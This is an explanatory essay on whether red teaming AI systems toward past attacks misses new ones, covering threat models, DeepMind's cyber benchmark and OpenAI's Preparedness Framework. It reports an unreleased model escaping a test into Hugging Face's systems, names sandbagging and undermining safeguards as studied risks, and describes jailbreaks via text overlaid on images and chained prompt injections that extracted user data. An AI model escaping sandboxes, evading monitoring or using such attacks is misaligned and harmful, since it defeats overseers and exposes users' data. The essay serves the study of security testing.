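# Does Weighting Red Teaming Toward Past Attacks Blind It to New Ones?

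## What does it mean to test a system against realistic attacks?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The system may be a computer network, a war plan or an AI model. The people or programs that attack it are the red team, and they report to the owner what they broke and how.

A red team can try only a few of the enormous number of possible attacks, and the usual advice is to pick realistic ones. The advice is sensible, but it carries a risk, because an attack that nobody has made seldom looks realistic beforehand. The size of the risk depends a good deal on what "realistic" means, and testers use the word in at least three ways.

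### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early 19th century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

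Computer security took up the practice in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once from separate terminals. One user's program could now reach another user's data, and on military machines some of that data was secret. RAND staff began trying to get round the controls of these systems on the government's behalf. In 1970 a defence task force under Willis Ware of RAND concluded that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every possible set of conditions. Two years later a panel working for the Air Force reported that "tiger teams", an early name for such testers, had beaten the security controls of existing systems whenever they tried. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) tell this story in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. (Majumdar and colleagues date the tiger teams to the 1990s, some twenty years too late.)

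A successful attack proves that a system has a hole, but a failed one proves much less because the team cannot have tried everything. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about AI models. It adds that a company planning a red-team exercise has to predict what harm its model might do. Those predictions determine who joins the team and which scenarios they try, so any harm the company fails to predict becomes a blind spot.

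The US military has long had a broader view of red teaming. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted devil's advocates and independent critics as red teams alongside people who play the enemy. It valued all of them as a hedge against surprise, especially catastrophic surprise. Interest in unexpected attacks was therefore part of red teaming before AI researchers adopted the practice.

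Red teaming spread to the wider AI field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In AI red teaming, testers typically know what a model is supposed to refuse and write one prompt after another to try to get the model to produce it.

### How a red team differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests. The tester submits the same prompts to every model and scores the answers. This makes models easy to compare, and a developer can rerun the set after each change. But the tester doesn't choose later prompts based on earlier failures.

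Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a system at Microsoft Research, *CART*, to close that gap. One AI model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the response. The system stores the verdict and uses it to choose the next test. It starts by sampling every category of risk on its list, then devotes more of its remaining tests to the categories where it has found failures. For every target with a baseline, it found more failures than replaying the fixed prompts did. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the resulting failure rate to predict how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the system deliberately searches for failures.

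In practice the two activities overlap. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red teaming used to produce mainly descriptions of what was vulnerable and which approaches worked. Now it often produces an attack success rate, the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge counted as successful. People want to compare these rates, which leads testers back to fixed sets of attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that tries to avoid this by generating new attacks during each run and scoring them for novelty, measured as distance from its starting prompts and from the patterns in public benchmarks.

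### Threat models, classes and coverage

Before testing, a careful team writes down a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would cause harm. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) complain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams often skip this step or leave the threat model implicit, whereas teams in ordinary computer security would model the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers.

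Chouldechova and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form for jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Their threat model has three parts, (*s*, *D*, *C*). The rule *s* assigns each response a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if not. *D* is a probability distribution over the harmful requests an attacker might make. *C* covers the conditions, including the attacker's resources, the attacker's information, and any limits on method. Together, the three parts define the probability that the attack success rate estimates. An attack outside *D* and *C* therefore adds nothing to the rate, even if it would work every time, and nobody can tell from the rate alone that it is missing.

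An attack class is a family of attacks that work by the same mechanism, such as phishing. Security specialists keep one public catalogue of types of weakness, CWE, and another of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, CVE. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to make the same distinction, because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix and one weakness can allow any number of separate attacks.

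Coverage is the share of possible attacks that a set of tests examines. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a view of a system's whole "harm surface". Nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so testers measure coverage against a list they do have. The learning-based system counts how many of six threat categories its attacks have triggered, so even a perfect score gives no information about a seventh category. CART has a similar limit because it adapts only within the lists of risks and strategies that its operators set before the run.

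Critics complain that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over the ones users would name. Kennedy and colleagues report on public exercises as a remedy, including one that enrolled 457 people in the United States. The organisers of that exercise still chose its three scenarios, one of which was getting a film guide to reveal spoilers.

The last term is "adaptive attacker", which means someone who studies a defence and chooses the method most likely to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) breaks the process into four steps: propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and update the approach. In the human version, a competition with $20,000 in prizes, entrants typed in text, watched the AI agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Criminals and spies routinely work this way. A test that replays last year's attacks word for word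 leaves out this search for an attack that works.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

When testers call an attack realistic, they sometimes mean that it has happened before, as documented in an incident report or, better, hundreds of them. Prevalence weighting relies entirely on this kind of realism, because it divides testing effort among attack classes in proportion to how often people have observed each one.

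Others call an attack realistic if a known kind of attacker could carry it out, even if it has never happened. Such an attacker might be a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, whose skills, money and aims are roughly known.

"Realistic" can also describe the test rather than the attack. In this third sense, a test is realistic to the degree that it takes place in lifelike conditions, on the working system, with the usual defenders on duty. In the summer of 1945 the British flew full-scale mock raids against a German air defence command in Denmark, which they had captured intact, to test their electronic countermeasures. The equipment was real, but no German fighters took part, and most of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked that system during the war. The Defense Science Board still counts the exercise a success. Lifelike conditions matter for an extra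 reason with AI models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) relays the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

An attack can be realistic in one of these three senses but not another, as in Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise of June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that the attack on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities was a tabletop game, while the attack on the computers of US Pacific Command was an actual intrusion. According to Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), the team seriously degraded the military's command and control using off-the-shelf equipment and tools common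 on the internet.

Both halves were realistic in the second sense, since the supposed attackers were states that Washington already regarded as hostile. The NSA professionals who played them, though, may have been more skilled than a real North Korean team of 1997. Only the intrusion was realistic in the third sense, and neither half was very realistic in the first. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes an observer who considered this the first time the US military was thoroughly beaten in cyberspace, and even then only in simulation. A planner who insisted on precedent would have had little reason to run the exercise. Within months, a real incident known as SOLAR SUNRISE exposed the same weakness in the military's arrangements for responding.

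### Four ways to lack precedent

An attack is unprecedented when something about it does not appear in the record the testers use. The mechanism may be new. Language models, for example, made indirect prompt injection possible, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI assistant reads and obeys them. The combination of steps may be new, as in the script of Eligible Receiver, which combined computer intrusions with a ship hijacking and hostage-taking, each familiar on its own. The kind of attacker may be new, as when an AI agent works against the company that runs it and the software itself, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, is the adversary. Or the scale may be new, as it would be if a fraudster used a model to research and write a separate phishing message for each of ten million people.

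Attacks can come from new kinds of attackers, or at a new scale, without using a new technique. AAP notes that ready-made AI attack tools are now on sale in underground markets, and a person with little skill who buys one may use only methods that every catalogue already lists. A jump in what AI models can do could therefore produce unprecedented attacks without anybody inventing a technique.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely the testers categorize attacks. Almost every jailbreak prompt is new if they compare exact wording, but hardly any attack is new if their categories are broad enough. Prompt injection, for example, could be grouped with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, because in both cases a system treats data as instructions. Testers can decide by asking whether tests written for the old category would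 have exposed the new attack. Tests for SQL injection would not have exposed prompt injection, so prompt injection is new for a red team's purposes.

### The question

These distinctions narrow the dispute. Testing under lifelike conditions doesn't exclude any kind of novelty, because a team can try an unheard-of attack on a live system as easily as a familiar one. The first meaning, taken strictly, excludes all four kinds. The second is looser, since a known attacker might combine old steps in a new way or even find a new mechanism. But a tester who starts from known attackers will tend to miss a new kind of attacker, and will miss attacks on a scale those attackers couldn't manage before.

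Few people defend the strict version. Sinha and colleagues argue for imitating real adversaries because red teaming is expensive and the number of possible attacks is huge, but they allow speculative threat models that have some grounding in reality. The US Navy's programme for protecting missile submarines, begun in the early 1970s, went further and used physical principles to assess which threats were technically feasible.

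Finding such threats does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. The Defense Science Board reports that engineers in the US missile defence programme had to design against threats identified by intelligence, but only had to evaluate their designs against countermeasures that red teams had thought up. The red teams' countermeasures tended to have little effect on the programme. The programme also asked small groups of young officers and civilians to devise countermeasures from commercial parts. They had recent engineering degrees and no classified information about the defences. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether this had changed much.

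*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current AI red teaming tends to cover a narrow set of risks: those that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance, or are behind prominent public controversies. A team that stopped weighting attacks by past frequency could therefore still miss new ones.

The first question is whether, when effort is scarce, choosing tests because an attack has happened, or because a known kind of attacker could carry it out, leaves new mechanisms, combinations, attackers and scales under-tested. The second is whether that matters. Even if they are under-tested, it might not matter if defences built against familiar attacks also stop unfamiliar ones, or if red teams are so poor at finding unprecedented attacks that their effort would do more good if directed at the attacks that are certain to come.

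## How do red teams decide which attacks to test?

Most red teams begin with a record of past attacks, such as a public catalogue, an intelligence report on the gangs that target a particular bank, or a company's own logs of people misusing its AI model. The testers then pick a handful of attacks from it. Some teams test only what somebody has seen before, while others may add an invented attack. OpenAI has gone furthest toward favoring new dangers, at least on paper. Under its rules, a danger that existed just as much without advanced AI doesn't qualify for the closest attention.

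### Catalogues of observed techniques

In computer security the standard record is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It is arranged as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal the attacker has at that stage, such as getting into a network or getting data out, and the entries in the column are techniques for achieving it. "Spearphishing attachment", for example, is an email to a chosen victim with a harmful file attached. "Pass the hash" means logging in with a stolen hash, the scrambled form of a password, without learning the password itself. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, stress that these entries come from real-world observation.

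Testers often combine the matrix with the cyberattack chain, a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a harmful file or program (weaponization), delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software that stays on the system, sets up remote control, and carries out the attack's goal.

In adversary emulation, the red team chooses a known attacker, looks up its techniques in the catalogue, and carries them out in order against the client's systems, checking at each stage whether the defenders notice. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored espionage group that uses social engineering to get into the networks and cloud accounts of activists, journalists and academics. A client who commissions an emulation of APT42 learns whether its defences would stop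 the group if it behaved as it did when investigators last saw it. This is useful, but the client learns much less about whether its defences would stop a group that nobody has documented.

Relying on records of past attacks can limit a red team in two ways. The team may test only recorded techniques, and it may favor the ones recorded most often. A team that works through every technique in ATT&CK faces only the first limit. It tests a technique that investigators have seen a handful of times just as it tests one they see daily, but it can't find unrecorded techniques this way. If the team also weights by prevalence, rare techniques in the catalogue get little or no testing too.

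### Tests that bank supervisors require

Financial regulators have made adversary emulation a formal procedure, through schemes such as the Bank of England's CBEST and the European Central Bank's (ECB) similar TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a common standard for red-team tests on live production systems, in which threat intelligence determines what the testers do. CREST's *TIBER EU* explains that the testers copy the methods of real attackers who, according to that intelligence, pose a genuine threat to the institution. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

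A threat intelligence provider first drafts a report on the threats facing the bank being tested. Under the ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the people running the test select scenarios from that draft before the provider finalises the report. The provider then briefs the red team. The ECB's *Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) calls for a plan in which the testers set aside time in each scenario to get into the bank's systems, move through them to the goal, and get out again.

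The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules on choosing scenarios. Under its Article 10, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, the choice should take into account whether real threats lie behind each scenario, what the supervisor's test managers think, whether the testers judge the scenario feasible, and how large, complex and risky the bank is. At most one of the selected scenarios may have no basis in current threats, and it can be forward-looking and even fictive, provided it has high predictive value.

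The regulators considered attacks without precedent, but they set a maximum for them and no minimum, so a bank that tests only known threats complies fully. Whoever proposes an invented scenario must also show that it has predictive value. Feasibility may exclude even more, because testers can't carry out an attack that depends on an AI model much stronger than any they can use, however predictive it might be. They could still simulate its later stages, for instance by giving themselves access that only such a model could have gained and seeing how the defenders respond.

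### How Google DeepMind built a cyber test from past attacks

Google DeepMind instead wanted to know how much an AI model would help somebody carry out a cyberattack, and it built its tests largely from the historical record. Rodriguez and colleagues describe each step, so we can see exactly where they relied on that record.

Some stages of an attack have always been expensive. Finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, can take an expert months, and that expense has kept the most sophisticated attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI makes those stages cheap, many more people can attempt them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose tracking the cost of attacking the way statisticians track inflation, with a "basket of cyber goods" of typical attacks, and judging how dangerous a model is by how much it lowers the basket's price.

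Price indexes have long been slow to include new products, which enter the basket only once enough people are buying them. A basket of typical attacks is slow to include new attacks for the same reason. Rodriguez and colleagues promise to keep updating their basket, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

To choose which attacks to test, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from 20 countries, in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. The attempts included requests that known state-backed groups had made to Gemini, Google's model. Much of this activity was routine, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, polishing the wording of email scams, or asking for help with a script. They also used a public database of major cyber incidents and the files of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates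 break-ins.

They then narrowed the field by three criteria. One was prevalence, or how often an attack type turns up in real incidents. Another was severity. The last was how much the attack type stood to gain from AI, with a preference for stages where human skill or time had been the limit. Seven types came through:

- phishing, which tricks people into handing over access
- malware, such as ransomware and worms
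- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops responding
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, which plants harmful code in a web page that others will open
- zero-day attacks

The team then looked for the stages that cost an attacker most, which it calls bottleneck analysis. Ten security experts at Google examined 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days and how much money an average Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert reviewed or matched every estimate. The team converted days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

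Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. These are rough figures from a small sample, and one unusual case can heavily skew them. For example, the average cost of the last stage, in which the attacker carries out the attack's goal, is $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

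The team used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside company that had kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model has to break into something and find a hidden string of text. Each one targets at least one bottleneck. The benchmark also weights the techniques at each stage by how common they are in real attacks.

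Rodriguez and colleagues weight techniques by prevalence. If a technique's weight were simply its share of all recorded uses, one that made up 30% of the record would count thirty times as much as one that made up 1%, and an unrecorded technique would have zero weight, however well the model performed it. But they don't give their formula, and they report ordinary success rates, so it's hard to tell how much difference their weights made.

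The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, giving it 30 turns at each challenge and one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

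That conclusion was soon out of date. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. These percentages aren't comparable with Gemini's 22% because OpenAI used different challenges, but a score from early 2025 is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What the DeepMind method catches and what it misses

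DeepMind made some allowance for novelty. Zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the defenders didn't know about, are one of its seven types. Its criterion of likely benefit from AI is also forward-looking. The scoring allows for new methods too, because a model passes a challenge if it finds the flag, whatever method it used.

The zero-day category is narrower than it sounds, however. Attackers have used zero-days for decades, usually in a familiar way. They find a flaw, write an exploit, and use it before a patch arrives. Each flaw is new, but the mechanism and the kind of attacker may not be. Preparing for that sort of novelty is valuable, and most of the security industry already tries to, but it doesn't prepare anyone for a new class of flaw. For example, experience with zero-days in web browsers was little help against prompt injection.

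The forward-looking criterion has a limit too. DeepMind applied it to attack types drawn from incident records, so it could move a known type up the list but had little chance of adding an unknown one. The cost estimates also describe humans working without AI, on routes that human attackers once chose. A model for which reconnaissance takes almost no effort might take a route that no human team would consider, such as studying every employee of every supplier to find the weakest. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as costs change. They also name autonomous AI agents as a source of new threats, but all 13 case studies are attacks by people, and the basket has no separate category for an agent that attacks without being told to.

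Still, going through the whole attack chain broadened testing. The team found that AI developers had mostly tested whether models could exploit vulnerabilities, and had neglected whether they could avoid detection or keep access after a break-in. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts at what the team calls operational security, mainly staying hidden, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few challenges per skill, but the gap is wide. Without a good record of past attacks, testers may just test whatever is easiest to score rather than test more inventively.

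### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's approach starts from what a model might make possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company issued that April, is the document that governs how it tests for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI measures an ability closely, as a "tracked category", if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

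- **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the ability to the harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would reach the level just described.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

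The net-new criterion stands out for anyone worried about bias towards the past because it nearly reverses prevalence weighting. Ordinary phishing fails the test because it is among the most common attacks in the world. The criterion also counts an attack as new if its scale or the kind of attacker is new, even when the technique is old.

Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI set two capability thresholds for each area: High, for models that make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical, for models that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent".

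| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices make known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal |
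| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. The strictest rules therefore apply to the attacks with the least history. OpenAI explains in the cybersecurity entry that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Weighting attacks by frequency would give such scarce attacks almost no weight.

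OpenAI also writes in a footnote that experience with past models is an important guide to existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms before those harms have ever happened.

The criteria do exclude attacks that nobody has thought of or can measure, since a person must describe a danger before anyone can judge whether it is plausible or measurable. OpenAI partly makes up for this with "research categories", abilities that fall short of the criteria but seem worth studying. In 2025 there were five: acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI undertook to develop threat models and better measurements for them. The categories let the company include concerns it couldn't yet test, but only those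 that somebody had already identified.

### The missing category of "unknown unknowns"

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), went further. It tracked four risks, which were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that this list was almost certainly incomplete, and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. The Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk and argue for adding them to the list. It also had to report monthly to OpenAI's leadership and board, and could ask for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly.

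OpenAI's sample scorecard included a row for unknown unknowns, with a risk rating of "low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrations, but OpenAI also sketched tests that could justify the rating in each of the other four rows, and it offered none for this one. It's difficult to see what such a test would be. To search for unknown unknowns, OpenAI proposed following new research and monitoring how people misused its models. Misuse monitoring also records past events, though very recent ones, and it can detect a new attack only after someone has tried it.

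The 2025 version has no such row or workstream, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, considers a serious mistake. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework now covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI now deals with an unknown danger by revising the framework once the danger is known. Mowshowitz thinks the whole purpose of the old category was to count unknown dangers as a threat before anyone had identified them.

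Mowshowitz's underlying objection is to listing dangers at all. OpenAI's procedure depends on people being able to list the risks and deal with them one at a time, so a model passes if nobody can think of a way for things to go wrong. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work for models that do only what humans could anticipate. But it fails against an opponent smarter than the people writing the list, because such an opponent will look for a move that isn't on it.

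Failing to imagine an attack seems to do less damage when measuring capabilities than when choosing safeguards. A threshold such as "can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended systems" describes an ability. A model with that ability will show it in testing even if the testers haven't imagined how someone might later use it, so the threshold covers many attacks that nobody has written down. This assumes that the model doesn't hide what it can do, which is why deliberate underperformance is on the research list. When OpenAI selects safeguards, however, it first identifies plausible ways a given release could lead to harm, then matches a safeguard to each. An attack that nobody imagined gets no safeguard of its own and can be stopped only by general defences that happen to apply.

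Mowshowitz's alternative also has more content than the sample scorecard suggests. He had numbered the old four levels from 1 for low to 4 for critical and rated an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, at about 2.2 for unknown unknowns, the equivalent of "medium". The rating was a judgement that nobody could check, but he could use it to record that the model's unexplored abilities were a reason for some caution. The 2025 rules no longer include a place to record that.

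The criteria can exclude a danger that people have already named, as they did with persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles persuasion under its ordinary usage policies, and the framework explains that persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion was really excluded because the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, which would make the harm irremediable in practice. That criterion came from Meta, whose framework OpenAI credits as an influence on all five criteria.

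Fortune (2025) found opinion split, with some other specialists praising the same document for its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards. The two sides were partly responding to different changes, since OpenAI had added several unprecedented dangers to its list but removed the one entry that covered dangers not listed.

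### The other companies and the European code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework both call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI says it took its system of capability and safeguards reports partly from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that rival frameworks share several of the faults he finds in OpenAI's. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company periodically red-teams its safeguards and updates its threat models as attackers' abilities and tactics change. How much these updates help with new attacks depends on how early somebody notices the attacks.

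The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires every signatory to assess four specified risks and to look for others. The four are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's framework that the evaluation group METR hosts, sets out a structured process for assessing these four and then considering what additional systemic risks a particular model might bring. In requiring a search for further risks, the code is closer to OpenAI's 2023 framework than to its 2025 one, although requiring companies to look for risks doesn't give them a method for finding any.

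OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy the code and a Californian law. It covers the same four risks, so manipulation is included again, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The document sets a far lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and covers only "foreseeable" risks. Its three tiers for cyber offence increase in novelty, from help with known methods, to automating and scaling up existing attacks, to devising new strategies. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

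### The rewrite that began in August 2026

Less than three months later, on 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach extending beyond its current framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a full rewrite and that the company denied it was only reacting to the breach.

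OpenAI had already described something very like the breach, so the breach does not prove that the company overlooked an unprecedented attack. In the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model able to act independently for long periods and get past monitoring or sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Undermining safeguards was also on the research list.

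OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not extended it to every run in which a model could use tools. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. His advice was to "expect the unexpected". The case resembles the American missile defence programme, whose engineers had to consider the countermeasures that red teams devised but did not have to design against them. In both cases, someone had foreseen the danger, but the people allocating effort devoted too little to it.

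The new monitoring depends less on having predicted the attack. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. All four describe what an attack does to its victim, whatever technique it uses, so the monitoring can still detect a new method. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

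It is less clear who would look for unknown dangers under the new rules. In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness team had the task of finding unknown unknowns. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, used the existing thresholds to designate Astra as the company's first Critical model. The closest thing to a successor is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, which groups the company's defences by stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff are using the model, and protections against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

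## Why do many practitioners want tests to stay close to real attacks?

OpenAI's net-new criterion favours dangers with little history, but many professional testers would rather start with what attackers already do. AI researchers developed the argument for this preference years before ChatGPT, in a dispute about images that fool computers.

### The knocked-over stop sign

In the 2010s researchers learned to make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and many papers proposed defences against them, citing security as the reason. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* who would actually attack a system this way.

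Well over fifty of the papers set nearly the same rules. The attacker gets a random image *x* whose correct label is *y*, and may add a change *δ* to it, as long as the size of the change stays within a limit *ε*. The attacker then tries to

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *L*, the loss, measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual method is to compute the gradient of *L*, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and to move the pixels in the direction that raises it. A defence does well if the classifier still labels most of the altered images correctly.

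Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and couldn't find a convincing one. The most common example in the papers was a subtly altered stop sign that makes self-driving cars crash. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them over. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter doesn't need invisible changes either, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture or one filmed off a television.

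Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one good example of a situation where the rules apply. They wanted research to lean towards real-world scenarios while still considering hypothetical future threats. Their standard is less strict than requiring a precedent, because an attack that nobody has tried still meets it if someone would have a reason to choose that attack over easier alternatives.

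### What attackers do instead

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of this for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them. The researchers examined some of these pages closely and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

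This evidence has gaps. The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the decades-old tricks come from a small subset of the rest. The sample also included only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. If an attacker had used gradients well, the detector might have classified the page as safe with high confidence, and no expert would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues end a talk on the work by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

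Their economic explanation is more persuasive. Attackers choose the method that works for the least money and time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Academic papers rarely account for money or effort. Four leading security conferences accepted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Three of those papers gave a price in dollars, and none measured human effort.

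Microsoft's AI red team came to a similar view after its own operations, which by October 2024 numbered more than 80 and covered over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) published eight conclusions from this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. One is that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computing power and typically full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In one operation, a model that could read images usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture as text. In another, testers chained several hand-written prompt injections to learn which internal functions a product had, get it to write a script that called them, and extract private user data.

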